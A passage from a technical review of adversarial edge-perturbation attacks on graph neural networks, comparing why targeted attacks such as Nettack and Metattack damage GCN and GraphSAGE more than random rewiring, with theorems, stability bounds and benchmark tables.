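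Chosen edges also do more damage because an adversary can pick neighbours that all belong to the same wrong class. A node is misclassified when a wrong class outscores its true class, so three neighbours from the same wrong class do more harm than three from different wrong classes. If all three must share a class, the expected number of nodes changed by chance falls from 1.9 to about 0.06.

### Several changes at one node

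Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula that shows why changes at the same node reinforce each other. It applies to a simple layer that adds up the features of a node's neighbours, without weights or self-loops. For a set $P$ of changed edges, the expected squared change in the layer's output is

$$\sum_{\{u,v\}\in P}(K_{uu}+K_{vv})+2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}\in P}s_{uv}\,s_{uv'}\,K_{vv'}$$

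where $s_{uv}$ is 1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion, and $K_{vv'}$ is the average product of the features of $v$ and $v'$. The left-hand sum counts each change separately. The right-hand sum runs over pairs of changes that share a node $u$, and it is positive when the two push $u$ in the same direction.

If every $K$ is 1, as if the nodes involved had identical features, three inserted edges with no nodes in common each change the sums at their two ends by 1, so the total squared change is 6. If all three edges meet at one node, that node's sum changes by 3, which contributes 9, and the three other ends contribute 1 each, for a total of 12. If the three new neighbours had unrelated features, the total would still be 6 even with the edges meeting at one node.

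Deleting a same-class neighbour and inserting one with opposite features also reinforce each other, because the two minus signs cancel. Zhang and colleagues see this as a justification for DICE, which makes exactly these two kinds of change. But DICE picks its edges at random across the whole graph, so at a 5% budget few of its changes share a node, and it gains little from this reinforcement.

Real attacks concentrate their changes. *GUARD* (2022), a paper on defending GNNs, counted how often each of three attacks on single nodes connected a target to each of the other nodes. The 50 nodes chosen most often, about 2% of the nodes in Cora, accounted for almost 90% of the choices on that dataset. On PubMed, the top 50 accounted for 80%. The attacks kept reusing a small set of harmful neighbours for different targets.

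*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) found that harmful edge changes also cluster when the task is to classify whole graphs, often sharing end nodes or lying close together. Attacks on a GCN tended to merge communities or break them up, while attacks on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, tended to strengthen communities.

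### Nodes that are already close to an error

The worked example gives every node the same threshold. In a real graph, some nodes change class after one wrong edge and others can keep their class after a dozen, and an adversary can look for the ones that change easily.

One reason for the difference is degree. In a plain mean over a node and its $d$ neighbours, a new neighbour gets the weight $1/(d+2)$, which is a third for a node with one neighbour and a seventeenth for a node with fifteen. This fits the targeted tests on Cora, where nodes with few neighbours were the easiest to attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, likewise argue that attacks tend to avoid well-connected nodes because the average over a node's neighbours is more stable when there are more of them.

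The other reason is that an adversary can target nodes with small margins. In the five-paper graph, paper 4 has a margin of 0.366 and paper 1 has a margin of 0.793. Random edges reach both papers equally often, but an adversary would start with paper 4.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the number of fragile nodes. Adding 5% more edges at random lowers a GCN's accuracy by about one point, or about 25 nodes on Cora's main component. According to the table, 398 nodes receive at least one wrong-class edge by chance. If nearly all of the errors come from nodes with a threshold of one, then about 6% of all nodes (25/398), or 156 nodes, have that threshold. An adversary who could identify them would need 156 edges to change them all. The other 97 edges in the 5% would be enough to change 48 nodes with a threshold of two, for a total of 204 nodes, or 8 points of accuracy.

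The stronger attacks reduce accuracy by 6 to 13 points at a 5% budget, so the estimate is in the right range. It uses numbers from different experiments and assumes an all-knowing adversary, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, it shows that an adversary who can find a small group of fragile nodes can produce a gap of this size without any unusual weakness in the model.

### Wrong-class neighbours

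A new edge does most harm on a homophilous graph when it joins nodes of different classes. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model. With $C$ classes, their Theorem 1 assumes the following:

- Every node's features are a mixture of its class and a constant, $x_v=p\cdot\mathrm{onehot}(y_v)+\frac{1-p}{C}\mathbf 1$, where onehot is a row with a 1 for the node's class and 0 elsewhere.
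- A share $h$ of each node's neighbours has the node's own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The model has two layers without ReLU and computes $\bar A_s^2XW$, where $\bar A_s$ takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours.
- The training set contains at least one node of each class, and the training nodes, the target and the nodes around them all have $d$ neighbours.
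- The adversary changes one edge after training. The node at the other end has $d_a$ neighbours, and the model classifies it correctly.

If $h\ge1/C$, the attack loss (the target's margin with its sign reversed) rises only when an edge change lowers homophily, by adding a neighbour from another class or removing one from the same class. Changes at the target also do more harm than changes two steps away, which agrees with the Nettack experiments.

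The proof has three steps. The assumptions make the averaged features of all training nodes in a class identical, so there is a weight matrix $W$ that classifies them perfectly. With it, the target has a margin of exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues then change one edge at the target and calculate the new margin. For an added wrong-class edge or a removed same-class edge, the loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal L=\frac{(d+1)(C-1)\,S}{(d_a+1)^2\,\big(d(hC-1)+C-1\big)^2}$$

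$$S=d_a\big(d(hC-1)+hC+C-2\big)+(d+2)(C-1)$$

The two opposite changes give the same result with a minus sign, so whether the loss rises or falls depends on the sign of $S$. If $hC\ge1$, no term in $S$ is negative and the last is positive, so $S$ is positive. The loss therefore rises for the two changes that lower homophily and falls for the two that raise it.

To simplify the algebra, the proof keeps all the averaging weights fixed when the edge changes, and gives the new edge the weight $1/(d_a+1)$. A real mean would adjust the weights and give the new neighbour $1/(d+2)$. The table shows the effect of this simplification for a target with four neighbours, seven classes and $h=0.8$. The last two columns are recalculated with all the weights adjusted, assuming that every other node has four neighbours.

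| Neighbours of the new neighbour | Fall in margin, Theorem 1 | Fall in margin, plain mean | Fall in margin, GCN weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The main conclusion still holds, because a wrong-class neighbour lowers the margin in every cell, but the strong effect of the new neighbour's degree does not hold. With a plain mean, that effect reverses, because a new neighbour with few links absorbs more of the target's features and becomes less misleading. In a GCN, a neighbour with few links gets a larger weight but one with many links has a larger sum, and the two effects almost cancel.

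With a real mean, adding a wrong-class edge and removing a same-class one generally do different amounts of harm, a difference that fixing the weights also removes. For example, if a node has three same-class neighbours and one wrong-class neighbour, 80% of the mean comes from its own class, counting the node itself. Removing a same-class neighbour lowers this to 75%, while adding a wrong-class one lowers it to 67%. The adversary also has far more insertions than deletions to choose from, since the average Cora node has about four edges to delete and more than 2,400 to add.

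Zhu and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions by running Nettack with one edge flip per target. They counted only flips that were effective against nodes the GCN had classified correctly.

| Graph | Effective changes | Insertions | Joined different true classes | Joined different predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
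| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

On Cora, 149 of the 150 changes were insertions, and the one deletion removed an edge within a class. All 150 lowered homophily. The theorem's prediction therefore held without exception on the three citation graphs, although the real GCN and features break most of its assumptions.

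Zhu and colleagues note that not every change that lowers homophily is an effective attack. About six in seven random insertions on Cora already join different classes, so an adversary gains very little over random insertion just by avoiding same-class edges.

### Heterophilous graphs

FB100, a Facebook network, has two classes and a homophily of 0.531, which is close to chance. Snap Patents, a patent citation network, has five classes and a homophily of 0.134, which is below chance. Under Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2, the best change depends on the degrees of both nodes when the homophily $h$ is below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

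If the target has at most $C-2$ neighbours, only changes that lower homophily do harm. The same is true if the target has more neighbours but the other node has fewer than

$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

If both nodes are well connected and homophily is low enough, the rule reverses, and the harmful changes are the ones that raise homophily. The limit on homophily is

$$h<\frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}$$

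Snap Patents, for example, has five classes and $h=0.134$. If the target has 10 neighbours, no value of $d_a$ satisfies the inequality, so wrong-class edges are always the harmful ones. If the target has 20 neighbours, a same-class edge does harm once the other node has at least 31.

The reversal happens because most of a well-connected node's neighbours come from other classes. After one layer, their features outweigh the node's own, and its average points away from its class. Connecting the target to a well-connected node of the same class therefore pulls the target away from that class. A node with one or two neighbours keeps mostly its own features, so connecting it to a target from another class pulls the target away from the target's own class, as edges between classes usually do.

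Nettack hardly ever used the reversed case. Nearly all the nodes it connected to targets on these two graphs had one or two neighbours, and none had more than five, although the average node in FB100 has about 77. As the table shows, the attack connected many targets to nodes of the same true class, but the GCN had misclassified all of those nodes because their features and neighbours, the only information it uses, resembled those of another class.

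### Which neighbours mislead most?

*GUARD* found the same preference on homophilous graphs, where most of the new neighbours chosen in its three attacks had a degree of two or less. The preference was clearer on PubMed than on Cora. The recalculated margins above suggest that this isn't simply because poorly connected neighbours get more weight. A likelier explanation is that an average over two or three nodes varies much more than an average over fifty, so the most one-sided neighbourhoods tend to be small. An adversary searching for the most misleading neighbour will therefore usually find it among nodes with few connections.

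The clear preference for low-degree nodes comes from attacks on single targets, and harmful edges in general don't always share it. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) tested a poisoning attack on DeepWalk, the random-walk method, using Cora. The harmful edges involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and neither degree nor edge centrality (how important an edge is for connecting the graph) distinguished them from the others. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack, also a poisoning attack, had only a slight tendency to insert edges between nodes with few neighbours and nodes that were far apart.

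Averaging also makes a GCN sensitive to extreme neighbours. Suppose each neighbour contributes a positive number if it supports the target's true class and a negative number if it supports a rival. Five ordinary neighbours contribute 1 each. A typical wrong-class node contributes −1, so adding one lowers the mean from 1 to 0.67, and six are needed to make the mean negative. Adding a single neighbour that contributes −10 instead lowers the mean to −0.83.

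A single sufficiently extreme value can move the mean by any amount. An estimate's breakdown point is the share of bad values it can tolerate before it becomes arbitrarily wrong, which is zero for the mean and one half for the median. In the example, the median would stay at 1 after the extreme neighbour arrives.

An adversary who can only change edges has to use nodes already in the graph, so they can't invent a neighbour that contributes −10. On Cora, each feature records only whether a word is present, which limits the effect of any one neighbour. But the adversary can still search thousands of candidates for the most extreme one and reuse it for the next target, whereas random edges bring in typical nodes. This would explain why the attacks in *GUARD* relied on so few nodes, although the paper's counts don't show how extreme those nodes' features were.

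### Why wrong-class edges are not enough

Metattack's choices are less one-sided than Nettack's. Zügner and Günnemann sorted its changes to Cora-ML by type:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Insertions | 9.4% | 71.4% |

Changes that lower homophily (cross-class insertions and same-class deletions) make up 86.7% of the total, and the other 13.3% raise it. DICE makes only changes that lower homophily, yet at a 5% budget it did less than a fifth of Metattack's damage on this graph.

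Metattack does more damage than DICE partly because DICE uses half its changes on deletions, which do less damage than insertions. But this can't account for much of the difference. Of 399 changes, about 200 are cross-class insertions under DICE and 285 under Metattack, only 1.4 times as many. The rest of the difference must come from which cross-class edges Metattack adds.

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann compared inserted edges with ordinary ones by the distance between the two nodes before the insertion, the degrees of the nodes and the centrality of the edges. They found that none of these clearly separated the two groups, and called the question open. In 2023, Li and colleagues found a strong pattern when they looked at which nodes had labels for training, a factor the earlier comparison had left out.

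### Poisoning and the training nodes

Li and colleagues ran Metattack on Cora's main component, using 10% of the nodes for training. At a 5% budget, the attack made 253 changes, and 251 of them touched at least one training node. If the changes had been random, only about 19% of them, or 48, would have done so. When PGD was used as a poisoning attack, 242 of its 245 changes touched at least one training node.

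The model learns from the training nodes what each class's neighbourhood looks like. The edges Metattack changed had 264 endpoints among the roughly 248 training nodes, so the average training node had about one altered edge, compared with about four original ones. Random changes would alter about 0.2 edges per training node. Metattack therefore corrupts the training examples about five times as heavily as random changes, while leaving most test nodes' edges unchanged.

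Li and colleagues describe the effect as a distribution shift, which means that the data a model learns from differ systematically from the data it later classifies. They take the average features $\tilde x$ of each node's neighbourhood and compare their distribution among training and test nodes of the same class:

$$\frac1C\sum_{c}D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\big)$$

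$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Li and colleagues proved that, in a homophilous graph with two classes, normally distributed features and equal degrees, adding a fixed number of edges between training nodes and nodes of the other class causes a larger shift when there are fewer training nodes.

This also helps explain why DICE is a weak attack. DICE makes the neighbourhoods of training and test nodes noisier in the same way, so a GCN trained on the altered graph still learns from neighbourhoods like the ones it has to classify. Random changes do the same, which helps explain why a retrained GCN copes with so many of them.

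If the account is right, attacks should shift away from the training nodes when the training set is large. Li and colleagues varied the size of the training set with an attack budget of 10%. In the table, a density of 1 means that a part of the graph received the same share of the changes as it had of the original edges.

| Training nodes | Metattack density, training–training | Training–test | Test–test | Accuracy lost under Metattack (points) | Under PGD (points) |
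|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.007 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 |

Metattack changed its targets as the training set grew. With half the nodes in the training set, it spread its changes almost evenly between training and test nodes, and with 90% it concentrated on the test nodes. It did the least damage at intermediate training set sizes, where neither group was small. PGD kept attacking the training nodes however many there were, and it was nearly harmless by the time they made up half the graph. The effective attack therefore concentrates on whichever group is smaller, where each change has more effect.

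Two further tests strengthen the case because they change only the location of the edges. In the first, Li and colleagues made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes one-way. On both Cora and Citeseer, the attack did more damage than the original when only the training nodes received features through these edges, and much less when only the test nodes did.

They also restricted DICE and purely random changes to the smaller group, which was the training nodes on Cora and the test nodes on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. Both methods did considerably more damage, so choosing where random edges go makes them more harmful even when nothing else about them is optimised.

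The theory behind these results is weaker than the experimental evidence. Li and colleagues also proved that wrong-class insertions cause a larger shift than same-class deletions, but their proof requires, among other conditions, that $(2h-1)t>\Delta$, where $t$ is the share of nodes used for training and $\Delta$ is the budget as a share of the edges. On Cora with 10% training nodes, the left side is 0.061, so the condition holds at a budget of 5% but fails at 10%, even though attacks use more insertions than deletions at both budgets.

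The training-node account fits the weight-swap test, in which nearly all of Metattack's damage came through the model's weights. It can't explain the gap between chosen and random edges under evasion, because edges at training nodes have no effect on weights that are already fixed. Li and colleagues advise an evasion adversary not to waste changes on edges at training nodes. Under evasion, the gap has to depend on how many changes each test node receives, how close it is to being misclassified and how misleading its new neighbours are.

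### Bounds on the effect of rewiring

The explanations so far rest on particular attacks, and a better attack might behave differently. Stability bounds avoid this problem because they give an upper limit on how much any set of edge changes of a given kind can alter a model's output.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, derived one for degree-preserving rewiring with fixed weights. For a GCN with $L$ layers and $F$ features, each scaled to unit length, the output changes from $Z$ to $Z'$ by at most

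$$\|Z-Z'\|_F\le\sqrt F\,L\prod_{l}\|W^{(l)}\|\cdot\max_u\frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}}$$

The norm on the left is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. $R_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the lowest degree among the neighbours that $u$ loses or gains.

The fraction comes from the GCN's weights, which this kind of rewiring changes only where it replaces an edge. Each replaced edge at $u$ and its replacement have weights of the form $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, so one rewiring changes row $u$ of the matrix by at most two such weights. The largest total change in any row limits the effect on one layer, and the factor $L$ accounts for the change building up over the layers.

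One rewiring gives a fraction of 0.67 if all the nodes involved have 2 neighbours. If they have 50, the fraction is 0.039, which is 17 times smaller. Rewiring between well-connected nodes matters little because each edge has a small weight in the sums at both ends. A link between a node with 100 neighbours and one with a single neighbour gives an intermediate value of 0.14.

Concentrating changes on one node has the opposite effect. Ten rewirings at a single node with 20 neighbours give 0.95 if its old and new neighbours are equally well connected, while ten rewirings that involve separate nodes of the same degree give 0.095, the same as a single rewiring.

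An adversary can choose poorly connected nodes and hit them repeatedly. A random choice among edges reaches a node with 50 neighbours 25 times as often as a node with 2, so random degree-preserving rewiring uses much of its budget on well-connected nodes, where it can do little damage. It also seldom hits the same poorly connected node twice.

Kenlay and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose in practice. A small value guarantees that the output barely changes, but a large one doesn't prove harm. The output can also change a lot without changing any predicted class.

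Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks through the Lens of Small Perturbation*, bounded the expected change when each edge has some probability of being altered. Their bound for a single layer has the form

$$\mathbb E[\text{change in output}]\le\sum_m p_m b_m$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that edge $m$ changes and $b_m$ is a limit on that edge's effect. Under random changes, every edge contributes in proportion to its probability, so the total depends on the average $b_m$. An adversary can pick the edges with the largest values.

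The values are largest for edges between clusters because they depend on how much the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian differ between the two ends of an edge, and these eigenvectors are nearly constant inside a dense cluster. On a homophilous graph, where clusters roughly match classes, most edges between clusters connect nodes of different classes.

Testa and colleagues illustrated this on artificial graphs with three clusters of ten nodes, where the task was to classify whole graphs. Accuracy fell quickly when they altered edges between clusters but hardly changed when they altered edges inside them. However, they had defined the two classes by the number of edges between clusters, so altering those edges could change a graph's correct class. The test confirms that the model used those edges, but it provides little evidence about node classification.

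### Worst-case features and average features

Kenlay and colleagues' bound has to hold for any node features, including patterns that real data never contain. Zhang and colleagues replaced this worst case with an average. For a layer that multiplies the features by a matrix, let $E$ be the change in that matrix caused by the altered edges. The expected squared change in the output is then exactly

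$$\mathbb E\|EX\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(EKE^\top)$$

where $X$ is one feature, with a value for each node, and $K$ holds the average products from the earlier formula. The symbol tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A set of changes scores highly only if it affects patterns that are common in the data. The average is over node features, for a fixed set of altered edges. It is not an average over random edges, so comparing it with the worst case doesn't give the adversarial-random gap.

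Zhang and colleagues used the formula to build an attack, Prob-PGD, that looks for the edges with the largest expected effect on the output. They compared it with random flips and an attack based on the worst case. Each method changed 1,000 edges of Cora (about 19%) after training. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten trained models.

| Model | Clean | Random | Worst-case attack | Prob-PGD |
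|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Simplified GCN | 80.3% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |

The attack based on the worst case did slightly less damage than random flips on all three models, so optimising for features that the graph doesn't have evidently didn't help. Prob-PGD did more damage, but on the GCN it beat random flips by only 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between models.

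On the GIN, the lead was 15 points. A GIN sums the features of a node's neighbours without dividing by degree, so the effects of several changes at one node add up in full, as in the example with three edges. A GCN gives each neighbour less weight as a node gains neighbours, which removes much of the benefit.

Prob-PGD tries to move a GCN's output as far as possible in any direction, without using the classes, and it did hardly more damage than random rewiring. PR-BCD, which uses the classes and concentrates on nodes with small margins, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 19 points with a 10% budget. The graphs and budgets differ, but not by enough to explain the gap in damage. Under evasion, adversarial rewiring seems to harm a GCN more than random rewiring mostly because it pushes nodes towards a particular wrong class that they are already close to.

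## Is GraphSAGE more robust than GCN?

GraphSAGE kept more correct predictions than GCN under most attacks on small citation graphs. On a larger citation graph, the most damaging attack misled GraphSAGE more often than GCN. Both results are hard to interpret because, for most of these attacks, researchers used a GCN or a simplified GCN to choose which edges to change, then applied the same changes to both models.

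### The weight on a node's own features

As the five-paper example showed, edge changes don't affect the half of GraphSAGE's first-layer output that comes from a node's own features. GCN doesn't keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours', so when paper 4 gained a neighbour, the weight on its own features fell from 1/3 to 1/4.

Zhu and colleagues made this argument precise in their Theorem 3, which compares two linear layers:

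$$f_s=\bar A_sXW,\qquad f=\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)XW$$

In the first layer, $\bar A_s$ takes the unweighted mean over a node and its neighbours, a simple stand-in for GCN. In the second, $\bar A$ takes the mean over the neighbours alone, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the node's own features. GraphSAGE concatenates the node's own features with the neighbour mean instead of adding them, but it can produce the same mixture for any $\alpha$ if the upper half of its weight matrix is $\alpha W$ and the lower half is $(1-\alpha)W$.

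The theorem uses the simplified homophilous graph of Theorem 1. Suppose homophily $h$ is above $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and $\alpha$ is above $1/(1+d_a)$, where $d_a$ is the number of neighbours of the node at the other end of the changed edge. Then any single edge change that lowers the target's margin lowers it by less in $f$ than in $f_s$.

As in Theorem 1, the target starts with a margin of 1. Adding one wrong-class neighbour, or removing one same-class neighbour, lowers the margin by

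$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d_a\big(C(\alpha+(1-\alpha)h)-1\big)}$$

A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the numerator and raises the denominator, so the margin falls less.

With seven classes, $h=0.8$ and four neighbours per node, setting $\alpha=0.2$ gives the node's own features the same weight as those of each neighbour, which is the plain mean. The fall is then $(0.8\times6)/(4\times4.88)\approx0.25$. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is $(0.5\times6)/(4\times5.3)\approx0.14$. The target keeps its class in both cases, but the larger $\alpha$ leaves more room for further changes.

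The theorem is about a two-layer model, but its proof analyses only one layer. The proof also keeps the averaging weights fixed when the target gains a neighbour, as the proof of Theorem 1 did. The table shows how the example changes when the adversary adds a wrong-class neighbour and neither shortcut is used.

| Calculation | Fall in margin, plain mean | Fall in margin, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
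| Formula from the proof | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| One layer, averages recalculated | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Two layers, averages recalculated | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The larger weight on the node itself still helps, but the second layer removes about half the benefit, because the first layer has already mixed the misleading neighbour's features into the node's own representation.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained GraphSAGE will use a large $\alpha$. In this simplified graph, a model with any value of $\alpha$ can classify the training nodes perfectly, so fitting the training labels doesn't favor a robust value. Only experiments can show how much weight GraphSAGE puts on a node's own features in practice.

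### The 2022 benchmark

Zhu and colleagues tested both models with two layers of 64 hidden units, training on 10% of the nodes. They used Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges for the global test, and Nettack with as many flips as the target had neighbours for the targeted test. For each of three sets of changes, they drew 60 targets at random, because they thought the usual practice of choosing targets that a GCN classifies correctly would give the GCN an unfair advantage.

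The table shows accuracy after poisoning, along with the accuracy of a feature-only network trained on the same nodes. The Metattack rows cover all test nodes, and the Nettack rows cover only the target nodes.

| Attack and graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GraphSAGE, clean | GraphSAGE, attacked | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 83.1% | 32.0% | 82.2% | 54.7% | 64.6% |
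| Metattack, Citeseer | 75.3% | 49.4% | 74.6% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| Nettack, Cora | 82.8% | 18.3% | 82.2% | 36.7% | 64.4% |
| Nettack, Citeseer | 72.8% | 20.6% | 70.6% | 31.7% | 70.6% |
| Nettack, PubMed | 85.0% | 5.6% | 84.4% | 33.3% | 86.1% |

On Cora, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 51 points and GraphSAGE's by 28. Of the 180 Cora nodes that Nettack targeted, the GCN still classified 33 correctly and GraphSAGE 66. The two models had nearly equal accuracy on the original graph, so GraphSAGE's lead under attack did not require worse accuracy there. The lead is least certain for Nettack on Citeseer, where GraphSAGE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points over the three sets of changes.

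GraphSAGE was still less accurate than the feature-only network in every row. It could have matched that network with zero weights on its neighbours, but training didn't produce those weights.

Under evasion, Metattack lowered the accuracy of both models by less than 2 points on Cora, to 81.3% for the GCN and 80.6% for GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE's large lead under this attack therefore comes from retraining on the altered graph. Theorem 3 assumes fixed weights, so it can't explain that lead directly. The theorem fits the Nettack results better, where under evasion on Cora the GCN classified 23.9% of the targets correctly and GraphSAGE 44.4%.

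GraphSAGE also did better under Nettack on the two heterophilous graphs. On the Facebook network FB100, GCN misclassified every target after poisoning, while GraphSAGE classified 33.9% correctly. On the patent network, GCN classified 2.2% correctly and GraphSAGE 16.7%. Under Metattack, both models lost only 1.6 to 3 points on these graphs, and GraphSAGE lost slightly more than GCN on both.

The benchmark has no random control, so it compares the models' accuracy under attack but not their adversarial-random gaps.

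### Is the own-node term responsible?

GraphSAGE differs from GCN in other ways besides its own-node term, such as having more weights and an average that doesn't depend on the neighbours' degrees. Zhu and colleagues also tested five other models that keep a node's own features separate in some way. After Nettack poisoning on Cora, these models classified between 21.7% and 58.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 18.3% for the GCN. But the accuracy of one of them, GPR-GNN, fell to 35.3% under Metattack on Citeseer, well below the GCN's. Keeping the own-node features separate seems to help in most cases, but how much it helps depends heavily on the rest of the model.

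An ambiguity in an existing defence allowed a more direct comparison. The defence simplifies the adjacency matrix before giving it to a GCN, and adding self-loops after this step instead of before gives each node's own features more weight. Zhu and colleagues tested both versions. At the setting where their clean accuracies on Cora were closest (78.0% and 76.6%), the version with more own-node weight had 60.1% accuracy after Metattack poisoning, compared with 47.8% for the other. The standard deviations were 5 and 8 points, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

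### Tuned models and a larger graph

Ngo and colleagues tuned every model before attacking it, and GraphSAGE was again the most resilient of their four undefended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Averaged over the three graphs and budgets of one to five flips per target, GraphSAGE misclassified 44.8% of Nettack's targets under evasion. The next best model, a GIN, misclassified 48.5%, so the GCN misclassified at least that many. Under poisoning, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0%, and the other three models misclassified between 53.4% and 57.4%.

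This lead is much smaller than in the 2022 benchmark. That may be partly because a fifth of the targets were the best-connected nodes, which every model handles well. Ngo and colleagues also capped the budget at five edge flips, and their tuning could replace GraphSAGE's mean aggregation with a sum or a maximum.

On OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, which model was more robust depended on the attack. The first three rows of the table show GraphSAGE's error rate under evasion. The last two show how much more damage SGA did than the control, L1D-RND.

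| Flips per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE under L1D-RND | 16.7% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 34.7% |
| GraphSAGE under PR-BCD | 20.7% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| GraphSAGE under SGA | 40.7% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| SGA minus control, GraphSAGE (points) | 24.0 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| SGA minus control, GCN (points) | 20.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

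With five edge flips, SGA misled GraphSAGE on 71.3% of its targets and the GCN on 58.7%. PR-BCD misled GraphSAGE less often than the GCN, at 28.0% and 39.3%. SGA's result matters more because robustness concerns the worst an adversary can do, and SGA misled both models more often. By that measure, GraphSAGE was less robust than the GCN on this graph. The gap between the models was also larger under SGA than under PR-BCD at every budget.

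Ngo and colleagues used a single data split for OGB-arXiv, with three training runs. They chose targets from the nodes that each model classified correctly, so each model had its own list of targets. The difference under SGA is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but another split could give a different result. The experiment doesn't show whether the size of the graph, its degrees or the tuned settings caused the reversal.

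GraphSAGE could have a smaller gap between its error rates under adversarial and random flips without being more robust to attack. On Cora, three fully random flips per target caused GraphSAGE to misclassify targets more often than the GCN. If an attack caused equal error rates in both models, GraphSAGE would have the smaller gap only because random flips caused it more errors.

### Attacks designed on another model

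The main objection to GraphSAGE's lead is that nearly all of these attacks computed their changes on a GCN-like surrogate. An adversary with access to GraphSAGE itself might have found more damaging changes. Ngo and colleagues deliberately kept one surrogate per attack because a real adversary may not know the architecture.

PR-BCD's results fit this objection. With a GCN as its surrogate, it beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings against the GCN. Against GraphSAGE, it no longer beat even FGA, the simple gradient attack. On OGB-arXiv, it did less damage to GraphSAGE than L1D-RND at every budget above one flip, although L1D-RND uses no model. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, even a mismatch between a simplified GCN and an ordinary one seemed to weaken an attack by about 12 points. A loss of that size could explain all of GraphSAGE's lead over GCN on Citeseer in the 2022 benchmark, but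 only part of its lead on PubMed.

Other results suggest that the surrogate isn't the whole explanation. SGA also uses a simplified GCN as its surrogate, yet on OGB-arXiv it did more damage to GraphSAGE than to the GCN. The 2022 benchmark also included the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour but mixes the node's own features into the same sum. A GAT also differs from Nettack's surrogate, yet after Nettack poisoning on Cora it classified 13.9% of the targets correctly, fewer than the GCN. This comparison is limited because a GAT is more similar to a GCN than GraphSAGE is.

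The best test would run the same attack directly on each trained model. Ngo and colleagues did this with PR-BCD for some defended models and report only marginal differences from the version with a fixed surrogate. That result may not hold for an undefended GraphSAGE. The original tests of GOttack, which is based on the structural roles of nodes, included GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE. According to Ngo and colleagues, those tests used fixed settings and no repeated random splits, so they are a poor basis for ranking the architectures.

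### Certificates for GCN and GraphSAGE

Certificates avoid the surrogate problem because they don't depend on any attack. Zhu and colleagues computed them by randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, the certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that a certain number of edge changes can't alter the vote's result. The table shows the average number of changes covered by this guarantee for correctly classified nodes. The random copies only had edges added in the first two rows and only had edges removed in the last two.

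| Change and graph | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions, Cora | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Insertions, Citeseer | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Deletions, Cora | 6.50 | 6.12 |
| Deletions, Citeseer | 7.50 | 7.20 |

GraphSAGE's guarantee against edge insertions, which make up most attack changes, is about twice as large as GCN's, though GCN has a slightly larger guarantee against deletions. So GraphSAGE's advantage on small citation graphs doesn't seem to be due only to the surrogate model.

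The guarantees are weak, however. An average of 0.34 insertions means most nodes have no guarantee against even one inserted edge. The guarantees also apply to the vote, not to a single run of the original model. A missing guarantee doesn't prove that a harmful change exists.

### Exact verification of GraphSAGE

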